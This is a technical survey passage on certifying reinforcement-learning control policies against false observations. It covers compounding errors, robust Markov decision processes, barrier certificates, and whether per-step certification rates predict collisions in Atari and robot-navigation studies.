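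A distance of 0.01 is very small for a steering policy. If the policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its steering angle, a shift of $d$ in the average angle gives a distance of about $0.4\,d/\sigma$. (Zhang and colleagues give a coefficient of about 0.8, because their lemma omits a factor of one half that their theorem uses.) With a $\sigma$ of two degrees, the certificates would have to guarantee that the average angle shifts by no more than 0.05 degrees at every state, because the theorem uses the maximum distance over all states. For a deterministic policy, any change in the action gives a distance of 1, so the theorem is useless unless the action never changes.

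### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the actions of an expert, such as a person steering a robot by remote control. The copy is never perfect, and its small errors can take the robot to places the expert never visited, where the policy has no examples to copy and its errors can grow. Researchers call this growth compounding error.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this growth can be exponential even in a stable system. In their main result, the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially, whether the expert steers or nobody does. The learner sees demonstrations but does not know the dynamics and cannot try out its policy. It must return a simple policy, meaning one that is smooth, has no memory and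 has the same random variation in every state.

Under these conditions, some tasks let a learner match the expert's actions to within a small error $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states. But every learning method incurs, on at least one of these tasks, an extra cost of at least a constant times $1.05^H\epsilon$ over $H$ steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. For 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130. If the dynamics may be unstable without steering, the factor becomes $2^H$, and no type of policy avoids it in systems with enough dimensions.

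The proof for stable dynamics uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In one instance of the construction, each step multiplies a sideways error by $1.2+a$ in the first system and by $-0.95+a$ in the second, where $a$ is the learner's correction. The expert knows which system it is in and cancels the error at once, with $a=-1.2$ or $a=0.95$. But the demonstrations contain no sideways errors, so the learner cannot tell which correction to copy. Even with the best compromise, $a=-0.125$, the error grows by 7.5 percent per step in both systems. Taking no action would be safe, because a second coordinate would then limit the error, but copying the expert's demonstrated actions removes that limit.

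Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on such a system. With ordinary imitation, error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while error in deployment rose, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

Loss can grow exponentially even when the Lipschitz constants are modest. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the loss grows as $2^H$, although the dynamics have constant 1 in both state and action and the policies also have constant 1. The drift recursion gives the same rate, since $\rho=1+1\cdot1=2$.

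*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies. One is action chunking, in which the policy observes once, carries out a fixed sequence of actions, and then observes again. If the system is stable without steering and the chunks are long enough, the total error over a trajectory is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. On a simulated running robot that lacks this stability, chunking made the results much worse.

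Their second remedy, meant for such systems, is to add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The demonstrations then show how the expert recovers from small errors. With a mixture of noisy and clean demonstrations, the error bound grows only in proportion to the horizon. Training on the states that the learner's own actions produce can have a similar effect. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that such training reduces exponential growth to polynomial growth in a plasma control problem.

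Lazzati and colleagues dispute part of the explanation for chunking. They argue that chunking limits compounding errors mainly because the policy acts on older observations, from before much error had built up. A policy that chooses a new action at every step from a delayed observation has the same theoretical bound. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot tasks, delayed policies succeeded in 94.0 percent of attempts, compared with 89.2 percent for chunked policies and 68.9 percent for policies that used the latest observation at every step. But on a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame, delayed policies succeeded in 51.6 percent of attempts and chunked policies in 75.2 percent. Lazzati and colleagues attribute chunking's advantage there to its combining several predictions, as an ensemble of models does.

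### From imitation errors to observation errors

A policy acting on false observations can be seen as an imperfect copy of the same policy acting on correct ones. With false observations, as with imperfect copying, a small action error enters at each step, and the closed loop then amplifies or damps it. The drift recursion therefore applies to both problems.

The lower bounds do not apply to certificates, because they depend on a learner that cannot tell which of two systems it is in. A certificate concerns a finished policy, and an engineer may know the system it runs in. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilize them.

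An imitator's action errors can also grow as it strays from the expert's path, because the demonstrations contain no information about the states it reaches. This is how the imitator in the two-system example fails even though the expert's closed loop is stable. Action errors caused by observation errors cannot grow in this way if certificates keep the action within the same $U$ of the intended action wherever the robot goes.

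An adversary can choose each false reading so that the errors add up, whereas an imitator's errors are not chosen this way. The remedies used in imitation learning are also less reliable against an adversary. Action chunking gives the adversary fewer chances to mislead the policy, but one false reading then determines a whole sequence of actions. Noisy demonstrations teach a policy to recover from a displacement it can observe, so they do not help much if the false reading hides the displacement.

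### When nearby trajectories converge

Per-step bounds do give a trajectory bound if the closed loop is incrementally stable, which means that any two of its trajectories approach each other once the disturbances stop. In the exponential form used by Simchowitz and colleagues, there are constants $C\ge1$ and $\rho<1$ such that

$$\lVert s'_t-s_t\rVert\le C\rho^t\lVert s'_0-s_0\rVert+C\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\lVert u_k\rVert.$$

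Here $u_k$ is the action error at step $k$, in this case $\pi(\hat s_k)-\pi(s'_k)$. The first term says that a difference in the starting states fades. The second says that each action error fades too, so that old errors count for less than recent ones. If both runs start at the same state and every certificate limits the action error to $U$, the drift never exceeds

$$\frac{CU}{1-\rho}.$$

With $U=0.01$, $\rho=0.95$ and $C=1$, this gives 0.2, the same limit as the recursion. A larger $C$ allows a difference to grow for a while before it shrinks, and with $C=3$ the limit is 0.6. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a matching result for imitation. If the learned policy itself forms an incrementally stable loop with the system, its extra cost is at most a fixed multiple of its error on the expert's states, and that multiple does not grow with the horizon.

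This condition is stronger than stability in the everyday sense, which only requires the system to return to some resting state. It also conflicts with some tasks. For example, a robot might pass an obstacle on the left from one position and on the right from a position 12 centimetres away. The two trajectories are meant to separate, so the robot cannot be incrementally stable everywhere, though it can be incrementally stable near a path that clearly passes on one side.

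These assumptions only need to hold near the recorded path. Suppose that everywhere within 20 centimetres of it, the closed loop has $\rho=0.95$ and $b$ is at most one centimetre. If the drift is at most 20 centimetres at one step, it is at most $0.95\cdot20+1=20$ centimetres at the next, so the robot never leaves the region in which the assumptions hold. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove a more refined result of this kind for smooth imitators, which need to match the expert closely only in a small region around its path. If the recorded robot always stays more than 20 centimetres from the obstacle, the attacked robot does not collide either. This conclusion requires a known clearance and a proved $\rho$, and the per-step certificates provide neither.

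Measurements suggest that engineers cannot assume a small action error will shrink over later steps. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) added a small error to one action of a simulated robot arm, at many states in 12 tasks, and tracked the effect over the following steps. A state counted as stable if the fitted trend showed the error at least halving over the measured steps, and as unstable if it showed the error at least doubling. For the tool-hanging task, when the arm replayed recorded human actions for 24 steps, 1.4 percent of states were stable, 31.3 percent were unstable and the rest showed no clear trend. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step often removed the clear growth but seldom made the error shrink.

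Goyal's results also show the limits of using a single $\rho$. Errors usually grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so extending the early growth rate to a whole episode would exaggerate the drift. Over the first eight steps, 65.6 percent of the same tool-hanging states counted as unstable. However, the experiment followed one action error at a time, so it does not show how errors would accumulate if a new one occurred at every step.

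Trajectories can also diverge without failing. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimated how fast nearby states separate in simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole and running. Trained policies produced chaotic motion, in which tiny differences in the state grew exponentially, but the trajectories stayed in a region of high reward. A bound on the distance to a recorded run would soon become useless for such a policy. A proof that tracks sets of states through the closed loop could still succeed, because it only has to show that those sets stay inside the safe region.

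## Wrong observations compared with wrong dynamics

The drift recursion compared two runs with the same dynamics $f$, so every difference between them came from a false reading. But a robot can also go off course when every reading is correct and every action is the intended one, for example because it carries a heavier load than its designers assumed or drives into a side wind. Researchers model this uncertainty about the dynamics with robust Markov decision processes.

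### Two kinds of adversary

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition function $p$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of possible ones. The agent observes the true state. For each policy $\pi$, an adversary picks the transition function in $\mathcal P$ that gives the lowest expected return $R(\pi,P)$, and the designer looks for the policy that does best in this worst case:

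$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P).$$

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the robust Markov decision process back to 1973. Zhang and colleagues consider this model better suited to changes in physical parameters, such as mass and length, than their own state-adversarial process, in which only the observation is wrong.

For a fixed policy, an observation attack can be rewritten as a choice of transitions. At the true state $s$ the adversary shows the reading $\hat s$, the policy responds with the action probabilities $\pi(a\mid\hat s)$, and the next state follows the distribution

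$$P_{\hat s}(s'\mid s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

As $\hat s$ ranges over $B(s)$, these distributions form a set $\mathcal P_\pi(s)$, and the attacker picks the worst member. If the reward depends on the action, it also varies with $\hat s$. Every member combines the true dynamics with the policy's response to some observation in $B(s)$. If a verifier has proved action invariance at $s$, the set has only one member.

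Unlike $\mathcal P$, this set depends on the policy. An observation attacker cannot affect a policy that always drives straight ahead, but the wind can still push the robot off the road. This dependence makes good policies harder to find, because changing the action at one state changes the attacker's options at every state whose ball contains it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a state-adversarial process may have no memoryless policy that is best at every state. Grand-Clément shows that a robust process has such a policy if $\mathcal P$ is compact and convex and the adversary can choose separately at each state.

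### A misread distance and an icy road

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. It measures the distance every tenth of a second and brakes fully whenever the reading is 30 metres or less. On a dry road, full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop.

If readings can be wrong by up to 2 metres, an attacker can delay braking until the first measurement at which the true distance is 28 metres or less. The car covers 2 metres between measurements, so it starts to brake with more than 26 metres left and stops at least a metre short of the obstacle.

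On ice, suppose full braking slows the car by only 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 100 metres to stop. With perfect readings, it starts braking about 30 metres from the obstacle, as intended, and hits it at about 17 metres per second.

No permitted false reading could have had the same effect. At a true distance of 20 metres, every permitted reading is between 18 and 22, and the policy brakes for all of them. A tenth of a second later, the car is 0.8 metres per second slower on a dry road and 0.2 slower on ice. Action invariance holds in both cases because the proof involves only the policy. A more accurate distance sensor would not help, because the policy brakes too late for ice. The same limitation applies in games, where an opponent's moves are part of the dynamics.

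### From observation errors to action errors

A per-step certificate is still useful in an analysis of the dynamics, because it limits what a false reading can do to the action. For continuous actions, the bound $U_s$ gives the set

$$\mathcal A_U(s)=\{a:\lVert a-\pi(s)\rVert\le U_s\},$$

which contains every action that an observation error within $\varepsilon$ can cause at $s$. For discrete actions, the corresponding set contains each action that the verifier's bounds on the Q-values cannot rule out.

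An engineer can now replace the observation attacker with an adversary that picks any action in this set. This adversary can do everything the attacker could, so a safety proof against it also holds for false observations. The rest of the analysis uses only the dynamics, the intended actions and the sets $\mathcal A_U(s)$.

Suppose another car adjusts its brakes continuously. Its policy outputs a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, and certificates guarantee that a false reading changes this by at most 0.5 at every state during braking. The deceleration is then at least 7.5, and the car stops from 20 metres per second within 26.7 metres. The engineer can include uncertain dynamics in the same calculation. If a damp road may also weaken the brakes by up to 10 percent, the deceleration is at least 6.75 and the stopping distance is at most 29.6 metres.

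Some changes in the dynamics also act like action errors. Ice that cuts the deceleration from 8 to 2 has the same effect as a command that is wrong by 6, far more than the certified 0.5. A side wind may have an effect that none of the car's actions could produce.

The replacement loses some precision. A false distance might make a policy brake harder and steer less, or brake less and steer more. Separate limits on braking and steering also allow the car to do less of both, even if no reading causes this, so a proof can fail because of an impossible attack. As in the drift recursion, the bounds must also hold at every state the car might reach.

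### Choosing the worst case separately at each state

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the adversary's choice at one state does not restrict its choice at any other. The set then has the form $\mathcal P=\prod_s\mathcal P_s$, where $\mathcal P_s$ contains the possible transitions out of $s$. In the stricter sa-rectangular version, the choices for different actions are also independent. Zhang and colleagues' observation attacks have the same structure, since the false reading at one state does not limit the reading at another.

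Rectangularity makes the worst case easy to compute. For a fixed policy, let $v(s)$ be the lowest expected return from $s$. Then

$$v(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

A computer can find $v$ by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce it a hundredfold.

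Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof in which the agent has no choices. It moves around a graph and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is at its starting point. The adversary chooses the moves, but the probabilities of entering each point must add up to 1, which links its choices across states. To keep the reward as low as possible, the adversary leads the agent through every other point before returning it to the start. This is possible only if the graph contains a closed route that visits each point exactly once, and deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard.

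Rectangular sets can include combinations that never occur. Suppose a road has two exposed stretches and a steady wind blows all day from the west or from the east. A west wind causes a crash with probability 0.1 on the first stretch and has no effect on the second, and an east wind does the reverse. The risk for the whole drive is 10 percent either way. A rectangular set also allows a west wind on the first stretch and an east wind on the second, which raises the worst-case risk to $1-0.9^2$, or 19 percent.

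If the wind can turn during the drive, 19 percent is the correct figure. Grand-Clément proves more generally that when the adversary may choose again at every step after seeing the state, a memoryless policy has the same worst case over $\mathcal P$ as over the smallest rectangular set that contains $\mathcal P$. Whether a rectangular set is too pessimistic therefore depends on whether the uncertain quantity changes during the drive, as gusts of wind do, or barely changes, like the car's mass.

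In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue that sa-rectangular sets usually make attacks too strong to train against. In a small grid world with a large uncertainty set, the worst-case policy they computed avoided the path to the goal. They then weakened the adversary, aiming to let the agent recover 30 percent of the gap between the worst-case and normal returns, and the new policy went to the goal. Weakening the adversary may help with training, but it gives no guarantee for the original uncertainty set because it excludes the strongest attacks.

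### Uncertainty sets that link states

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, proposed a set in which a few shared factors determine all the transitions. Each factor $w_i$ is an uncertain probability distribution over next states, and every state and action mixes the factors with known weights:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_i u^i_{sa}\,w_i.$$

The adversary chooses each factor once, from its own set. With a single factor, two states must have the same distribution over next states, whereas a rectangular set would let the adversary choose a different one for each. In numerical experiments, policies designed for sets built from factors had higher returns than policies designed for a rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the estimated transitions.

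Grand-Clément's later results suggest that the links do not explain this advantage. If the reward does not depend on the next state, as in the 2018 model, a linked set of this kind gives every memoryless policy the same worst case as the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. The adversary makes each factor lead to bad next states, and the most harmful choice is the same wherever the agent is, so having to use it everywhere does not weaken the adversary. The advantage in the experiments must then come from the researchers' choice of rectangular set for comparison. A similar equivalence holds for a type of set in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that links only some of the states. If the reward does depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with one factor.

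The steady wind is a different kind of link because it does lower the worst case. The wind blows in the same direction on both stretches, and the direction that is worst on one is harmless on the other.

The "lightning does not strike twice" model of Mannor and colleagues lets an adversary change the normal transitions at most $k$ times in an episode. The worst case is easy to compute if the state includes a count of the changes so far, because the adversary can then choose separately for each combination of state and count. The same method works for observation attacks in which each error depends on the previous one, if the state includes the previous error.

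To design a policy with this model, Mannor and colleagues assume that the agent knows the count. Grand-Clément considers this an important limitation because an agent that sees only states often cannot tell whether the transition probabilities have changed. For example, a car may not detect that it has crossed ice if it has not braked. But an engineer evaluating a finished policy does not need this assumption, because only the adversary in the calculation has to track the count.

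### Certificates for perturbed dynamics

A lower bound on return does not rule out unsafe states. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, prove safety for whole trajectories while allowing the dynamics to be slightly wrong. Along with the policy, they train a second network $W$ that assigns a number to each state. The number is at most $\beta$ at every starting state and greater than $\beta$ at every unsafe state. At every state $s$ outside the goal with $W(s)\le\beta$, it must satisfy

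$$W(s)-W(y)\ge\eta\quad\text{for all }y\text{ with }\lVert y-f(s,\pi(s))\rVert_\infty\le\delta.$$

$W$ thus falls by at least $\eta>0$ at each step, even if every coordinate of the next state differs from the model's prediction by up to $\delta$. The system cannot enter an unsafe state before it reaches the goal, because $W$ would have to rise above $\beta$. It must also reach the goal eventually, because $W$ has a lower limit and cannot keep falling by at least $\eta$ forever.

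The researchers train until all the sampled states satisfy the conditions, and then a verifier searches for states that violate them. They add samples from around each violation to the training data and repeat the process until the verifier finds no more violations or 12 hours have passed. One of their methods keeps $W$ smooth. If $W$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and falls by at least $\eta_0$ per step under the exact dynamics, it still falls for any $\delta$ below $\eta_0/L$.

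The experiments involved keeping a pendulum upright and docking a spacecraft in two dimensions. In the main pendulum result, the certified $\delta$ rose from 0.0015 to 0.0084. The gain was smaller over five training runs, where the average rose from 0.0042 with ordinary training to 0.0081 with the best robust method. For docking, the average rose from 0.0086 to 0.0163.

In simulations of the pendulum, attacks that changed the next state by up to 0.01 reduced the ordinary controller's success rate to 39 percent, while the robust controllers succeeded in 69 to 89 percent of runs. With random errors of up to 0.05, all the controllers succeeded in every run, so testing with random errors alone would have missed the difference.

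The certified margin is physically small. A $\delta$ of 0.0081 allows an error of about half a degree in the pendulum's angle and 0.0081 radians per second in its velocity at each step. According to the task's equations, when the motor applies a tenth of its maximum torque, a 1 percent error in the pendulum's mass changes the next velocity by about this much.

Wang and colleagues leave errors in the observations and in the controller's output to future work. Per-step certificates could partly address these errors. As in the drift recursion, an action error of at most $U$ shifts the next state by at most $L_aU$. If $L_aU\le\delta$ at every state the proof covers, the guarantee also holds under false readings.

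For the pendulum, $L_a$ is 8, so the margin allows a false reading to change the torque by only about a thousandth of its maximum. A change of that size would leave no margin for a wrong mass or, if the engineer has learned $f$ from data, for errors in the model. A verifier might allow larger action errors by checking directly that $W$ falls for every torque within $U$ of the intended one, because a wrong torque shifts the pendulum's next state along a single line, while the present certificate has to cover shifts in every direction.

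## Measured certification rates and episode failures

A proof about whole trajectories, like the one by Wang and colleagues, needs a model of the dynamics, which designers of learned policies often lack. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) tabulates the available verification methods, and only three of them consider more than one step. Researchers therefore often record some episodes, run a verifier at every state, and report the share of steps that pass. This share proves nothing about other episodes, but it would still be useful if policies or episodes with a low share failed more often.

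### The action certification rate

Zhang and colleagues define the action certification rate as the share of actions in a set of recorded episodes for which the verifier proves action invariance. They measured it over 50 episodes in each of four Atari games, with an $\varepsilon$ of one grey level. Their method, SA-DQN, trains a DQN with an extra penalty if some observation in the norm ball could change the preferred action. One version searches for such observations with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the image slightly in the most harmful direction. The other penalizes a proved upper bound instead, which also trains the network to be easy to certify. For comparison, they trained an ordinary DQN on episodes in which half the frames were under attack.

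The table shows average scores without an attack and under a 10-step gradient attack.

| Game | DQN trained on attacked frames | SA-DQN, gradient attacks | SA-DQN, proved bounds | Certification rate with proved bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1 → −21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 25.4 → 0.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98.4% |
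| RoadRunner | 22,944 → 14 | 34,032 → 20,402 | 44,638 → 44,732 | 47.5% |

The agents in the first two columns of scores had a certification rate of 0 in every game. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, one of these agents lost every point under attack and the other won every point, so a low certification rate does not necessarily mean that a policy is fragile. The RoadRunner agent trained with proved bounds also kept its score under attack, although the verifier certified fewer than half of its actions.

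The second Pong agent may have won despite a rate of 0 for several reasons. The verifier's bounds may have been too loose for a network not trained to keep them tight. The attack may have changed actions that did not matter. Or the attack may have been too weak, in which case a better one would lower the score. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 steps, but only on the agents trained with proved bounds, whose scores did not fall further.

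High certification rates were more informative than low ones. The three agents with rates above 98 percent lost almost nothing under attack. For the two at 100 percent, the induction guarantees this in the recorded episodes. In Freeway, though, the certified agent scored lower without an attack (30.0) than the uncertified SA-DQN agent (33.9).

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) still uses the same definition of the measure, applying it to policy networks with a limited Lipschitz constant.

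### Where in an episode the certificates are strong

A single rate does not show which steps lack a certificate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, instead calculated a certified radius at each step, which is a distance within which no observation error can change the action. Their method uses randomized smoothing. It averages the Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. The radius is

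$$r_t=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest average Q-values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.05$, $q_1=0.6$ and $q_2=0.5$, the radius is about 0.006. Because the method estimates the averages from samples, each radius holds with 95 percent confidence. It also applies only to the smoothed policy, which may choose different actions from the original network.

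In Pong, the radius was small while the ball flew towards the opponent, grew after the opponent returned it, and was largest as the ball approached the agent's paddle. It dropped again when the opponent missed and the ball left the screen. This pattern follows from the formula, which gives a small radius when every move has nearly the same value, because $q_1$ and $q_2$ are then close. So the steps in Pong without a useful certificate were mostly those where the choice of action hardly mattered. This would also explain how an agent with a low certification rate can keep its score.

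Near-ties can be harmful. A robot that faces an obstacle head-on may value left and right equally, so its radius is close to zero. Either turn is safe if the robot completes it, but an attacker who keeps changing the reading can make the robot switch between them until it hits the obstacle. The Q-values do not reflect this danger, because they assume correct observations from the next step on. Wu, Li and colleagues treat each step independently and suggest certifying sequences of actions as an extension.

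### Certified states in robot navigation

The most direct evidence on episode failures comes from He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They simulated a wheeled robot crossing a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, using a laser scanner to measure distances. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends within half a metre of an obstacle, and their training method, VIA, limits the average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes. They compared VIA with six other methods, including TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions that here had no safety constraint, and RCPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the robot incurs too much cost.

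To test a recorded state, He and colleagues let every coordinate of the policy's input vary by up to 0.01. A verifier computes a range that contains every forward speed and turning rate the policy could output. They take the lowest, middle and highest value of each quantity and simulate the robot's motion for one control interval under all nine combinations. The state passes if the robot stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle in all nine cases. The safety rate is the share of recorded states that pass.

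This test measures safety more directly than action invariance does, because it allows the action to change as long as the resulting motion is safe. But it covers only one control interval, so a robot can pass while heading for a position it cannot escape. Only the range of actions is proven. He et al. note that the collision check uses sampled actions and is not a formal proof of closed-loop safety.

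| Method | Episodes with a collision | States that pass, all episodes | Successful episodes | Colliding episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 1.7% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| RCPO | 4.0% | 97.4% | 98.5% | 91.7% |
| TD7 | 12.0% | 95.1% | 97.3% | 84.7% |
| WCSAC | 12.0% | 95.6% | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| TD3 | 15.0% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 85.2% |
| CVaR-CPO | 24.0% | 94.1% | 96.5% | 87.2% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 36.0% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 86.4% |

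### Differences within one policy

In TD3's successful episodes, 98.9 percent of states passed the check, compared with 85.2 percent in episodes that ended in a collision. Failed checks were thus about 13 times as common in the collision episodes. The other six methods also had lower pass rates in collision episodes. Each comparison is between episodes of the same method, so differences between training methods cannot explain the gaps.

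Part of the association in this result follows from the definitions. An episode counts as a collision when the robot comes within 0.4 metres of an obstacle, the same threshold used in the check. At the last state before a collision, the robot's own action takes it across that threshold, and the nine test actions are close to this action, so this state will almost always fail the check. In a 20-step episode, that one failure lowers the certification rate by 5 percentage points.

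Earlier failures may also reflect only how close the robot was to obstacles. A robot that passes close to obstacles fails more checks and has more collisions, whether or not its policy is sensitive to observation errors. Nobody attacked the robot in these runs, so its collisions don't show what false readings would do. The distance to the nearest obstacle might predict the collisions just as well as the failed checks do.

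Even in episodes where TD3 collided, more than five in six states passed certification, so an engineer who checked one of these states at random would usually see no warning.

### Differences between policies

TD3 had a higher safety rate than RCPO (98.4 percent against 97.4) but almost four times as many collisions, so ranking policies by safety rate can put a more dangerous policy first. Across all seven methods, however, those with higher safety rates tended to have fewer collisions (rank correlation of about 0.74). With only seven methods, a correlation this strong could be due to chance.

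The safety rates of TD3 and RCPO also differ by only 1.0 percentage point. This is slightly more than TD3's standard deviation over five training runs, which was 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for RCPO. Collisions were rare. If each of RCPO's five trained policies attempted the ten test routes once, its 4 percent collision rate corresponds to two collisions in 50 episodes.

He and colleagues' averaging method may contribute to the reversal. They pool all states, so a long successful episode counts for more than a short one that ends in a crash. Weighting successful and colliding episodes by how often each occurred, and leaving out episodes that ran out of time, lowers TD3's rate to 96.7 percent and raises RCPO's to 98.2 percent. This weighting ranks the two correctly, but it is not an independent prediction because the calculation uses the collision rates.

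He et al. also varied how strongly VIA focuses on the worst episodes. When they narrowed the focus from the worst 90 percent to the worst half, collisions fell from 12 to 10 percent, but the safety rate also fell, from 98.7 to 97.6 percent. With the focus on the worst 10 percent, collisions fell to 1.7 percent and the safety rate rose to 99.1 percent.

The clearest mismatch appeared when He and colleagues moved the VIA policy from the simulator to a physical robot. In 500 trials, collisions rose from 1.7 to 8 percent, while the safety rate hardly changed, from 99.1 to 99.2 percent. That makes the safety rate a poor warning signal, although He and colleagues take its stability as a sign that the policy keeps its safety margins under real-world conditions. They attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise, delays between a command and the robot's movement, and other difficulties of physical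 deployment. The check has no term for such delays, and it covers sensor errors only up to the assumed 0.01.

### From a rate per step to a whole episode

A rate of 98.4 percent sounds close to complete, but a 100-step episode with this rate has 1.6 failed checks on average. If the steps were independent, the probability that all 100 pass would be

$$0.984^{100}\approx0.20.$$

If steps passed independently, 7 percent of 100-step episodes would pass at every step with RCPO's per-step rate of 97.4 percent, and 40 percent would with VIA's rate of 99.1 percent. For 99 percent of these episodes to pass at every step, the per-step rate would have to be about 99.99 percent.

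The steps are not independent, because a robot that is close to an obstacle now will usually still be close to it at the next step. If failed checks come in runs of four, an episode contains 0.4 runs on average. If those runs occur at random, about 67 percent of episodes have no failed checks. The average number of failed checks alone does not determine this percentage, which could be as low as 0 if every episode contained one or two failures, or as high as 98.4 if all the failures fell in 1.6 percent of the episodes.

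The same calculation applies to action invariance, for which the BankHeist agent's certification rate was also 98.4 percent. If its gaps were independent, an episode would average about 61 certified steps before the first gap, and the induction would guarantee nothing beyond that gap. Yet the attack lowered this agent's score by only about three points out of 1,235. The number of fully certified episodes determines how much the induction can prove without determining how often the agent fails.

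Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, avoid averaging over steps by estimating the probability that the robot crashes during an episode from a random starting state. They divide the possible starting states into small regions, compute bounds on all the trajectories from each region, and weight the results by how likely the robot is to start there. This method requires a model of the dynamics.

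### Other comparisons with success and collisions

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026), a stronger certificate again went with a worse policy. Ahmed trained four agents to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid and calculated a certified radius at 1,500 recorded states. The method with the largest average radius, 0.207, brought 57.5 percent of agents to their goals without an attack and 0.8 percent under the worst of 21 attack settings. The method that performed best under attack had a radius of 0.141, and its success rates were 95.0 percent without an attack and 77.5 percent under the worst setting.

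Ahmed produced the policy with the largest radius by training it to copy another policy's actions while enlarging the radius. When run, it reached states that the other policy had never visited, as happens when errors compound in imitation learning. The radii also describe a smoothed version of each policy, whereas the success rates are for the unsmoothed policy that Ahmed recommends deploying. A larger radius went with more success under the worst attack only among the three policies that worked well without an attack.

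Other researchers verify specific safety rules, such as "do not drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead", over a whole region of inputs. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) defines a violation rate as the share of that region in which the policy breaks the rule. Corsi and colleagues point out that this is not the probability of a violation in use, because some inputs occur far more often than others. A policy that breaks a rule in 5 percent of the region may encounter those inputs in every episode or never.

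In two studies of robot navigation, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) and *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), policies with lower violation rates on safety rules had fewer collisions. This is evidence for a link, but the safest policies in both studies came from methods that used violations of such rules as a training signal. The training may have reduced both violations and collisions, so the results do not show that the violation rate would predict collisions among policies trained in the same way.

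Verification can also find problems that ordinary tests miss. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), five navigation policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet the verifier found inputs that make each of them behave unsafely. These results are compatible because a policy that crashes in 3 percent of episodes still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 trials without a crash. The robot may also never encounter the unsafe inputs.

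*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) reports that 778 of 780 trained policies violated at least one of six rules about collisions and endless loops. A single pass-or-fail result for all six rules would therefore not have distinguished the safer policies from the less safe ones among those 778.

### How to test whether certificates predict failure

None of these studies tests whether certificates from the early part of an episode predict its outcome. An engineer could test this by running a single policy for many episodes. The prediction would use only certificates for states up to some step, for example 20 steps before the episode ends, so that certificates just before a collision cannot influence it. Successful episodes would need the same cut-off, or they could be compared with failed episodes at the same step number.

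The study would also have to separate the effect of the certificates from the effect of distance. It could first predict collisions from the robot's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle, then measure on new episodes how much adding the certificates improves the prediction. If they don't improve it, a distance sensor is a simpler warning system.

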